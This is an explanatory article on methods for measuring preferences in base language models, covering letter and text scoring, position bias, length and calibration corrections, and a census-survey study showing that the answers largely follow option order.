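# How to measure preferences in base language models that do not follow instructions

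## What a base model is and why it cannot simply be asked

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a given text continues. Developers turn base models into chat assistants by training them further until they reliably answer questions. Without that further training, a model continues a question as it would any other text, so asking it which animal, brand or political opinion it prefers often produces text that contains no choice. Researchers have found substitutes for asking, but it is hard to tell whether a substitute measures a steady leaning or a side effect of the prompt.

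### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are mostly whole words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given a text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. In Barolo's example, a model given the prompt "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

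To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops at a special end-of-text token or at a length limit. The same prompt gives the same text every time if the program always picks the most probable token, but the text can differ between runs if the program samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A single sampled reply is therefore a poor measurement of a preference, and many methods for base models read the distribution itself.

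The probabilities come from pretraining, a pass over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. At each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "participants" did come next and the model had given it a probability of 0.08, the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. At a probability of 0.16, the loss would have been about 1.83. The loss does not measure whether a continuation is helpful or answers a question.

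### From base model to tuned model

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example of the whole training sequence because the institute released its training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are the weights saved at successive points in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that produce the base model. The first is pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The second is "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of material selected for mathematics, code and question answering. The third uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle.

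Further training turns the base model into a tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model to predict good responses to instructions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the weights to favour the better answer over the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

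OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that the company made from its base model GPT-3 using human demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The procedure took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. OpenAI suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. If that is right, a base model may also have preferences that a plain question does not bring out.

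Base and tuned models are no longer clearly distinct. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining mix to prepare the model for later training stages. The base model was therefore trained on many instructions followed by responses, and a preference it shows may not come from ordinary web text.

### One question and its continuations

QSTN is a software package for giving questionnaires to language models. Its *Guide* to base models asks Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small model, "On a quiet afternoon, what would you most enjoy doing?" and lists four lettered options: reading a book, taking a walk, cooking a meal and listening to music. The model's continuation begins with a full stop and then "Each option is answered by a percentage", which reads like the write-up of a survey.

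The prompt did not show what kind of document it came from. In a questionnaire, the next line would be another question, perhaps about rainy mornings. On an exam sheet, it might be a note on how many marks the answer is worth. In a forum thread, somebody would reply that they like a long walk with the dog. All of these are reasonable continuations, and a base model can produce any of them.

When a user asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, in an example reprinted by The Decoder, it produced more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, instead of an explanation. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, compared this to guessing the pattern of "text on a random webpage".

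Newer base models do the same. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) asked three of them for a creative solution to the problems of Clara, an overworked student. Llama-3.1-8B continued with another question about what Clara should do. Gemma-3-12B added a marking note that promised partial credit for good ideas. Qwen3-8B produced a line about enticing donors. When a coding prompt ended with the marker that closes a block of code, base models often returned nothing, probably because that marker tends to come at the end of a document in their training data. Cheng and colleagues had to remove the markers by hand.

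The base model's marking note is a continuation of an exam paper, and its empty reply means only that the end-of-text token came up first. Neither should be counted as a refusal or a sign of indifference, because the model was not responding to a request, as a tuned model is when it declines to name a favourite. The forum reply is harder to classify, since it does contain a choice. But the choice belongs to an imagined poster, and the next random draw may produce a poster who prefers to stay in and cook. Whose preference such a sentence expresses is a separate question.

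### Prompts that end in a choice

The usual remedy is to write a prompt whose most natural continuation is a choice. Researchers do this in three main ways.

A completion template is an unfinished sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the". *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) studies how a preference for one animal passes from model to model, and measures that preference as the probability that the animal's name is the next token after such templates. The template does not list options, so their order cannot affect the result. But the researcher chooses the wording, and a different opening may bring up a different animal.

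A few-shot prompt shows several answered questions before the one being tested, for example: "Sea or mountains? Sea. Cats or dogs? Dogs. Tea or coffee? Tea. A book or a walk?" The pattern makes a short answer very likely, but it may also influence which answer the model gives. Here the sample answers alternate between the first and second options, so a model that continues the alternation will choose the second option, "a walk", whatever the question is about.

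The remaining method offers fixed options and reads their probabilities. QSTN ends its prompt with "Answer: (", which makes a letter the obvious next token, and the same small Qwen model now answers A. The probabilities are 0.658 for A (the book), 0.227 for B (the walk), 0.054 for C (cooking) and 0.061 for D (music). Researchers can measure the probabilities of the letters, as here, or of the words in each option, and the two approaches need different scoring formulas.

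Researchers can also train the model to answer in the required form, but they are then studying a tuned model instead of the base model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from three base models and always applied supervised fine-tuning first, because it teaches a model to put an option number where the answer belongs. They took the training questions from opinion surveys and varied the share of answers that matched one of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, from 0 to 100%. The models' answers followed the mix of opinions in the training data. On questions that the training had covered, they leaned towards the majority opinion even more strongly than the training data did. Training a model on the answer format can therefore also teach it opinions.

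### What a stable pattern of choice has to show

A base model's answering a prompt with a letter is not, by itself, evidence of a preference. Four tests help distinguish a stable pattern of choice from a result that depends on how the prompt happened to be written.

**Probability on the permitted answers.** Suppose A has a probability of 0.03 after the prompt, B has 0.01, and other tokens share the remaining 0.96. A is three times as likely as B, but together they hold only 4% of the probability, so the model will usually continue with some other text. The total probability on the permitted answers is called the menu mass, and it should be high. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) includes it among six tests of consistent choice taken from economics. Under ordinary sampling, the menu mass can never quite reach 1, because every token in the vocabulary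 gets some probability. QSTN's four figures add up to 1 only because the software keeps the four letters and leaves out the other tokens, so the menu mass in that example is unknown.

**The choice should stay the same when the options are reordered or reworded.** The book was option A and came first, so a single ordering can't show whether the model leans towards books or has position bias, a tendency to pick an option for its place or label. The standard precaution is order averaging, which means asking with the options in every order and averaging the results. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) does this for pairs of options. However, the average can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from a model with no leaning, because both score exactly 50% for each option.

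Buchanan and Foster gave twelve language models menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk. Moving an option to a new position could change how strongly a model favoured it, but the ranking of the options mostly stayed the same. The models' choices changed only when two options were nearly tied. It is therefore safer to claim that a model prefers one option to another than to claim how strongly it prefers it.

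A test of preferences should check that the model's answers change when the question does. A model that simply favours the more common phrase would rank "take a walk" above "cook a meal" in any order and under many wordings, so it would look very consistent. But it would also pick the walk when the question was which activity it would enjoy least. Tang and colleagues guard against a related error. They check that training has not made the name of their target animal more likely everywhere by also measuring its probability after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal's name would be out of place.

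**Pairwise choices should not form cycles.** If a model picks the book over the walk and the walk over cooking, it should not pick cooking over the book. Random choices among three options would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on pairs drawn from 500 described states of the world, and for the largest models the rate fell below 1%. A low rate is weak evidence without the other tests, because a model that always picks the first option will never produce a cycle if the researcher always shows the options in the same list order.

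### Choices and wants

A model that passed all four tests would show a regular pattern of behaviour, but this would not settle whether it wants anything, and researchers disagree on that question. Mazeika and colleagues take the coherence they found as a sign that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested a related idea by offering models a reward for better work, using outcomes the models had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model or affect what it does in other settings.

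Another reason for caution with base models is that a consistent ranking may only reflect the text they learned to predict. People write about dogs with more affection than about ticks, so a model that predicts their writing well will rank dogs above ticks whichever is listed first, and its rankings will contain no cycles. This pattern can still be called a "preference", as long as the word implies nothing about what produces it.

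The pattern is still worth measuring because it helps show where a finished assistant's leanings come from. If an assistant recommends one brand of running shoe, that preference may come from its pretraining text, the demonstrations in SFT, or later judgments about which answers are better. The evidence so far points to different stages in different cases. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, followed brand recommendations through three series of openly released checkpoints and found that the clearest shift came with DPO. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced stances on topics such as abortion and found that those set during SFT mostly survived later preference training. The two studies used different topics and training data, so both findings may hold.

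Separating the effect of pretraining from that of SFT requires measuring the base model, and this measurement is the hardest to compare with the others. Parikh gave the base models plain text to complete but prompted the tuned models through their chat template, the markers for user and assistant turns that tuned models are trained with. The prompt format therefore changed along with the weights between base and SFT. Giving every model unfinished sentences does not remove the problem. When Cheng and colleagues sent such sentences to tuned models through the chat template, the models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of completing the sentence.

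## From next-token probabilities to a measured choice

A next-token distribution covers the whole vocabulary, but a preference question has only a few permitted answers. In letter scoring, which reads a choice from the probabilities of labels such as A and B, researchers get from one to the other in five steps:

1. Write a prompt that ends just before the choice.
2. Run the model once and read the probability of each label as the next token.
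3. Add together the probabilities of different spellings of the same label.
4. Record the total, which is the menu mass, and divide each label's probability by it so that the shares add up to 1.
5. Repeat with the options in the other orders and average the results for each option.

Two options have two orders and four have 24, so the last step soon requires a lot of computation as options are added. Text scoring changes the second step by using the probability of each option's own words instead of its label, and it needs corrections for the options' length and wording.

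### The prompt and its labels

Base models do better with a plain pattern than with instructions. *Toward Stable and Consistent Evaluation Results* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models on mathematics and reasoning problems with four kinds of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4% with the instructions normally used for tuned models, and 12% with solved examples added. With a bare template of "Problem:" and "Solution:" it averaged 16% without examples and 37% with them. The researchers also stopped the model whenever it wrote "Problem:" again, to keep it from going on to another question.

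The token to read for each label depends on spacing, because most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, therefore puts a space before each label in the list of options, so that the letter there is the same token as the letter that follows "Answer:".

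A model may still spread its probability over several spellings of a label, so the third step adds their probabilities together. Buchanan and Foster count every token that matches the label, ignoring spaces and capitals. For Llama 3.1, seven tokens count as "A". One of them is the English article "a", which causes little error after "I choose Option". After "Answer:", however, a base model might continue with "a walk", and the probability of "a" would count toward option A even if the walk were option B.

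### An example with tea and coffee

Suppose a researcher asks a base model to choose between tea and coffee, once in each order. The numbers are invented.

| Order | P(A) | P(B) | Menu mass | Tea's share | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is A, coffee is B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Coffee is A, tea is B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 28% | 0.96 |

The first order alone suggests a two-to-one preference for tea. In the second order, tea gets 28%, so the average across both orders is 47%, which is close to no preference.

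Log-odds can separate the effect of position from the effect of content. The log-odds of A over B are ln(0.12/0.06), or 0.69, in the first order and ln(0.13/0.05), or 0.96, in the second. If we treat each figure as the sum of a position effect, which always favours A, and a content effect, which favours one drink, then swapping the drinks reverses only the content effect. Half the sum of the two figures is the position effect, 0.82, and half the difference is the content effect, 0.13 towards coffee. Buchanan and Foster use this half-difference to correct their own measurements. The position effect alone would give A about 70% even if the model favoured neither drink, while the content effect alone would give coffee only 53%.

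Order averaging has removed a constant pull towards option A. It can't show whether the pull came from the letter or the position, because A was always listed first. To separate the two, the researcher would also have to list option B above option A.

When the position effect is strong, averaging shares can give a very different result from averaging log-odds. Suppose the position effect is 5 and the content effect is 1 towards tea, both in log-odds. Tea then gets 99.8% in one order and 1.8% in the other. The average share is 51%, which looks like indifference, but the half-difference of the log-odds is 1, which corresponds to 73% for tea.

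Neither kind of average corrects for the low menu mass. In both orders, 82% of the probability is on tokens other than A and B. Some of it may be on the words "Tea" and "Coffee", which could favour a different drink from the one the letters favour. The model's written answer might then differ from the scored one.

Averaging also leaves in place anything that favours the same drink in both orders. If a solved example in the prompt mentions a pleasant café, it may favour coffee whether coffee is A or B. A question that the model misreads may have the same effect. The calculation assumes that the bias towards A is equally strong in both orders. Two measurements can't test this, because some combination of preference and bias will fit any two numbers exactly. The researcher needs more wordings or more pairs of drinks to check whether the bias is constant.

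### Softmax and random utility

The log-odds in the example have a direct source inside the model. Its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ is a sampling setting, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The sum is the same for every token, so dividing one token's probability by another's cancels it. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of A over B are the logit of A minus the logit of B.

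Economists use the same formula to describe human choices. In a random utility model, a person attaches a fixed utility to each option, adds some random noise and takes the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is exactly such a model, with

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where each εᵢ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that such a draw falls below a value e is exp(−exp(−e)). For a given εᵢ, the probability that token j's total stays below token i's is therefore exp(−exp(−(εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ))). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens and averaging over εᵢ gives 1 / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ), which is the softmax formula again. The result is Daniel McFadden's conditional logit model of 1972, with one practical advantage. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities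 from many choices, but they can read a model's logits directly.

This identity does not show that a model has a stable preference, because it holds for any set of logits, including those of an untrained network with random weights. It also makes "Paris" the highest-utility token after "The capital of France is". The utilities are specific to one prompt, so the logit of A when A means tea and the logit of B when B means tea are separate numbers, and the formula does not require them to agree. Within a single prompt, the options can't form a cycle, because any set of numbers can be put in order. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat consistency across prompts as something to test.

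Two of their tests are useful for checking a letter-scoring prompt. The completeness index is simply the menu mass. The reflexivity index comes from a menu that offers the same investment twice, once as A and once as B:

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

It equals 1 if the two labels are equally probable and approaches 0 as all the probability shifts to one of them. The position effect in the tea and coffee example would give about 0.61.

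A model can have a high menu mass and a low reflexivity index. Qwen3-14B had a menu mass of 1.000 but a reflexivity index of 0.001, because it put almost all its probability on one label when both labels referred to the same investment. Llama-3.1-8B had a lower menu mass, 0.902, but a reflexivity index of 0.836. After the half-difference correction, Qwen still favoured the investment with the higher return and lower risk in every pair that had one.

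Another test added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. In the softmax formula, a third token doesn't affect the odds between the first two. But adding an option changes the prompt, which changes the logits. The odds between the original options shifted in every model, by amounts ranging from slight to very large. All twelve models in the study were tuned, so the figures don't show how a base model would score.

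A high menu mass is also easier to get than it seems. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured it on exam questions with different parts of the prompt removed. Listing the options without the question raised the average menu mass from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only another 3 percentage points, but improved accuracy by 12. Much of the menu mass therefore comes from repeating the listed options, so although a low figure is a warning, a high one is little evidence that the question had any effect.

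### Letters or words

Letter scoring works only if the model can connect each option to its label, and a base model acquires this skill late. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on a large set of exam questions throughout its training. Its accuracy with letter scoring stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although text scoring already showed that it knew some of the answers.

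In text scoring, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no list of options. The researcher appends each option separately and computes the probability the model assigns to its words. Without a list, the model can't favour an option because it comes first. It also can't compare the options, so an answer such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Text scoring needs a separate calculation for each option, while letter scoring needs only one for the whole list, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out.

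Studies disagree on which method suits base models. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended leaving the answer options out of the prompt, because listing them made two of their three base models, GPT-3 Curie and OPT-30B, less accurate. Gu and colleagues found the opposite for stronger base models. On a set of school science questions, Llama-3-70B scored 94% with answer letters and 69% with answer text, but the eight weakest of their 15 models were near chance with letters. The studies probably disagree mainly because Wiegreffe and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models.

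Newer evidence supports this explanation. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of setups that differed in one choice to find scoring methods that give a clear and steady signal as training proceeds. For models with 2 billion parameters, text scoring won 76% of its comparisons and letter scoring won 20%. For three larger models, the figures were 61% and 38%. A hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores their words did best for the larger models in Norwegian. The researchers call the effect of size suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

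Luan and colleagues also recommend dropping the list. Their method for base models, called BOSE, scores each option as the missing text in a fill-in-the-blank question. With BOSE, scores followed the amount of training more steadily in five of their six comparisons. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the rank correlation between exam score and amount of training rose from 0.64 to 0.85.

Such choices can change a conclusion. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two reasonable setups, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. The setups differed in whether they used letters or text, and in several other details.

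### The penalty on long options

An option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Every extra token multiplies that product by a number below 1, so raw probabilities favour short options.

Suppose a model is given a question about how to spend an afternoon. The answer "reading" is a single token with a probability of 0.02. "Taking a walk" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.03, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.006. "Reading" therefore has the higher total probability, although the model is more likely to begin its answer with "taking". The usual correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. "Reading" then scores −3.91 and "taking a walk" scores −1.71, so "taking a walk" ranks higher.

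But with this correction, padding an option can raise its score. If the option becomes "taking a walk in the park", and the three new tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, the whole phrase becomes less probable, but its average score rises from −1.71 to −1.27 because the new tokens are on average easier to predict than the original ones. A researcher could make an option look more attractive by ending it with a familiar phrase.

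The average also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, reports that "himself" was two tokens in its models, while the other reflexive pronouns were one each. Dividing by the number of characters avoids this problem, but then "yes" scores better than an equally probable "no" because it has one more letter. Gu and colleagues found that this bias slightly improved some models' results on a yes-or-no test. They recommend not correcting for length when every answer is a single token.

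When a question has a right answer, researchers can choose among these formulas by accuracy. They can't do this for a preference question, which has no right answer, and the choice of formula may decide the result. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to a 40-item questionnaire on human values with value profiles based on how probable the models found different responses to scenarios. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.31 with raw scores and −0.04 with scores per token, while the agreement between the long and short versions of the questionnaire stayed at 0.74. A finding about preferences is therefore safer if it holds under both raw and length-corrected scores, or if all the options have the same number of tokens.

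### Synonyms and common words

Even when options have the same length, one can lose probability to synonyms that are not on the list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not listed. A less sensible option with fewer synonyms, such as "puddle", can then receive a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". In another example from the paper, GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chooses "Canada" when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

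The size of the problem has a limit. Synonyms outside the list can take at most the probability that the listed options don't have. Wiegreffe and colleagues show that they can't change the winner if

1 − menu mass < P(first choice) − P(second choice)

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, other texts share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable, at 0.55 to 0.45. The tea and coffee example fails the test by a wide margin, because 0.82 of the probability lies outside the menu and the gap between the options is at most 0.08.

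Holtzman and colleagues correct for wording by dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text:

score = ln P(option | question) − ln P(option | neutral text)

The neutral text is usually the end of the prompt, such as "the answer is:". The score measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so a rare phrase no longer loses just for being rare. In tests on the four sizes of GPT-3, this score was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the datasets. On one set of science questions, the largest model's accuracy was 33% with raw probabilities, 44% with the average per token and 58% with this score. But on a test that asked for the most natural continuation of a passage, the average per token did better than this score, with 77% against 54%.

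For preferences, this correction can remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose "tea" has a probability of 0.010 after "My favorite drink is" and 0.002 after "is" alone, while "absinthe" has 0.0004 and 0.00001. The model is 25 times as likely to name tea after the full prompt. But the full prompt makes tea only 5 times as probable as "is" alone does, and absinthe 40 times, so the corrected score ranks absinthe first. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction gives unfairly low scores to options that answer many different questions. The raw score measures how likely the model is to give an answer, and the corrected score measures how much the prompt raises that answer's probability. Both are reasonable measurements, but readers can't tell which one was used if a report states only that the model "prefers" one drink.

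The correction also seems to become less useful as base models improve. Qian and colleagues tested how well it separated a model's results from chance. It won 66% of its comparisons for the small models and 17% for the larger ones.

### Calibration with an empty question

Few-shot prompts introduce their own biases, which can change with every set of examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label short film reviews as positive or negative after four solved examples. Changing only the order of the examples moved the accuracy of one version from 54% to 93%. The model was biased towards labels frequent in the examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words common in ordinary text. When three positive examples came before a negative one, it predicted "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

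To correct the bias, they first measure it with an empty question. They keep the examples but replace the review with "N/A", which gives no reason to choose either label. In one prompt, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divide each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the empty question. If a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the results are 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, and 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". This correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

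A similar check for tea and coffee would offer "N/A" as both options, like Buchanan and Foster's menu of identical investments. Any difference between A and B would then be position bias. However, a model may treat an empty question as a strange document and show a different bias than it does on real questions. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found signs of this in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. On exam questions with four options, calibration with empty questions lowered its accuracy by 10 to 14 points and spread its answers less evenly over the letters.

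RBCorr estimates the bias from about 100 real questions in which each label is correct equally often. It averages each label's log-probability over these questions and subtracts that average from the label's score on the remaining questions. Bhatt and Ivanova tested six base models and their tuned versions. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, the correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59% to 88%. On the four-option exam questions, it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

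A preference questionnaire has no correct answers to balance, but putting each option under each letter equally often has the same effect. In the tea and coffee example, the average log-odds of A over B are 0.82. Subtracting this average from the two measured values, 0.69 and 0.96, leaves −0.13 when A is tea and +0.13 when A is coffee. Both results favour coffee by 0.13, the same as the half-difference. For two options, order averaging on the log-odds scale is therefore equivalent to RBCorr with a calibration set made from the question itself.

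Yes-or-no questions are harder because swapping "yes" and "no" in the prompt does not change what the words mean. The researcher has to reverse the question instead, for example by asking whether tea is worse than coffee. A base model may handle the reversed wording less well, and the difference would look like bias.

A correction from one experiment rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova applied their averages to other models from the same family, other prompts and other sets of questions. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the original improvement. Transfers succeeded 10% of the time between models, 10% between prompts and 22% between sets of questions. A researcher who compares a base model with its tuned version therefore has to estimate each model's bias separately, using the prompt that model will receive.

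## Lettered survey questions: answers that follow position

Opinion polls and censuses supply thousands of multiple-choice questions and records of how people answered them. By 2023, several research groups were giving these questions to language models, reading the probabilities of the answer letters, and comparing them with the answers of human groups. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether this procedure measures anything about the models. They found that base models' answers depended mostly on how the options were ordered and lettered.

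### The census experiment

The researchers took 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, age, schooling, health insurance, marriage, work and income. For comparison, they used the Bureau's records of about 3.2 million people.

Their 43 models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The base models included GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the tuned models included Llama's chat versions and GPT-4. Each prompt began with "Question:" and the survey question, listed the options on separate lines as "A.", "B." and so on, and ended with "Answer:". The prompts contained no solved examples. The researchers used letter scoring to read the answers.

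To measure how evenly a model spread its answer over the options, they used normalised entropy:

H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

Here k is the number of options and pᵢ is the share of option i. The value is 1 if all options are equally probable and 0 if one option has all the probability. Among Americans, the question about a person's sex has an entropy close to 1. The entropy is much lower for a question about whether the person gave birth in the past 12 months, because most people answer no.

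The base models' entropy changed little from question to question, though it should vary if their answers depended on the content of the questions. It depended much more on model size, rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The larger base models often had entropy close to 1 even with the options in the survey's own order.

### A-bias

The researchers suspected that the small models had low entropy because they favoured the letter A. They defined A-bias as

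A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the probability of the letter A, averaged over different orders of the options. The options move, but the letters stay in alphabetical order. A model with no leaning towards any letter scores 0. On a question with two options, a model that always answers A scores 0.5 and one that never does scores −0.5.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the question about giving birth. With "Yes" as option A, the letter A has a probability of 0.82 and B has 0.11. With "No" as option A, A has 0.80 and B has 0.15. After rescaling, A gets 88% in the first order and 84% in the second, so the A-bias is 0.36. The share of "Yes" drops from 88% to 16% when the options swap places. A researcher who used only the first order would conclude that the model expects 88% of people to have had a baby last year. The menu mass is above 0.9 in both orders, so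 checking it would not reveal the problem.

Every model had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, which tended to assign nearly all the probability to A. Tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models.

In a further experiment with five families of models, the researchers shuffled the letters and positions of the answer options independently to separate their effects. Both mattered on most questions, but the letter usually mattered more, especially in the smaller models. The effect of position shrank more clearly than the effect of the letter as models grew.

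The researchers guessed that models favour A because it is a common first word in English sentences. To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", which is an even more common first word, and the small models then favoured I instead of A. In another test, they labelled the options with letters that are about equally frequent in English, starting with R, S and N. The models showed a significant letter bias on somewhat fewer questions, but their position bias became considerably stronger. Choosing more neutral labels is therefore not enough to remove position bias.

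### What remains after averaging

In the birth example, order averaging gives "Yes" 52% and "No" 48%. The averaged answer has an entropy of 0.999, compared with 0.52 in the first order alone. After averaging, the base models' answers had an entropy of about 1 for every model size and question in the experiment.

An entropy of about 1 is compatible with a modest leaning toward one option. A 60% to 40% split has an entropy of 0.97, and a steady 60% would be an interesting result in a study of preferences.

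Averaging shares can also hide a leaning when the pull towards A is very strong, as in the earlier example with tea. This may explain some of the even answers from the smallest models. It doesn't explain those from the largest models well, because they often gave nearly even answers before any averaging. Log-odds don't correct the birth example either, since half the difference between the two orders is 0.17 in favour of "Yes", which is the wrong answer for most people.

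Census questions ask about facts, such as whether someone has health insurance, so evenly spread answers to them are not evidence that a model is indifferent. The prompt gives no information about the person, but a well-informed guess would match population rates, which for the birth question means a high probability for "No". The evenly spread answers suggest that the prompt failed to elicit a fact that large base models very probably learned from their training text.

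When a base model gives each letter a similar probability, it may be sensibly predicting the answer to an exam question about an unknown person. The prompt looks like an exam question, and on many exams the correct answer is about equally likely to be under any letter.

Tuning made the answers less uniform. The tuned models' entropy varied much more between questions, but their answers did not generally move closer to the census. Tuning clearly reduced the distance only among the largest models. A version of GPT-4 came closest to the census of all the models, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

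### Why even answers seem to represent some groups

Many survey studies ask which group of people a model's answers resemble most. To compare a model with a group on the census questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σᵢ mᵢ ln(mᵢ / gᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the model's share for option i and gᵢ is the group's share. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

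In a made-up example, a model gives 50% to each side of a question about a new road. Shopkeepers support the road by 55% to 45%, farmers oppose it by 55% to 45%, and commuters support it by 90% to 10%. The model's divergence is 0.005 from both the shopkeepers and the farmers, and 0.51 from the commuters. It appears to represent shopkeepers and farmers equally well, although they disagree about the road, and to represent commuters badly. Because the model has not taken a side, this ranking shows only which groups are most evenly divided.

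The models' answers to the census questions followed this pattern. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared them with the answers of each US state and found that the more even a state's answers were, the less the models' answers diverged from them. This was true of both base and tuned models, and of models with different training data.

The researchers then repeated the analysis with surveys that do ask about opinions and values. One was the American Trends Panel, with about 1,500 questions and 60 demographic groups. The others were the Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey, which together had about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. The researchers left out OpenAI's models because of cost. All the remaining models gave answers that were closer to an even split than to the answers of any human group, and the models again seemed most similar to the groups with the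 most even answers.

This offers a simpler explanation for a 2023 finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. They reported that base models best matched the opinions of moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics, and poorly matched those of people over 65 and widowed people. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the best-matched groups spread their answers most evenly across the options, compared with other groups in the same demographic category, while the over-65s and the widowed spread theirs least evenly. A model that ignored the questions and gave every option the same probability would produce the same ranking, so the ranking need not mean that the training text contained more writing by the best-matched groups.

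The explanation covers the ranking of groups, which averages over hundreds of questions. A base model could still lean one way on particular questions without changing that ranking much.

### Other wordings of the prompt

The researchers tried eight variations of the prompt in case one worked better, but the results stayed much the same. Some variations named the survey or asked for an answer from someone living in the United States. Others addressed the reader as "you", added instructions, or presented the question as part of an interview or a conversation with an assistant.

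However, none of the eight showed the model a real question with a real answer. One included an example of the format, but its question was just "Question 1" and its options were "Option 1" to "Option 3". This example shows where an answer goes, but not that the answer should depend on the question. It also marks C as the answer, which could add another bias.

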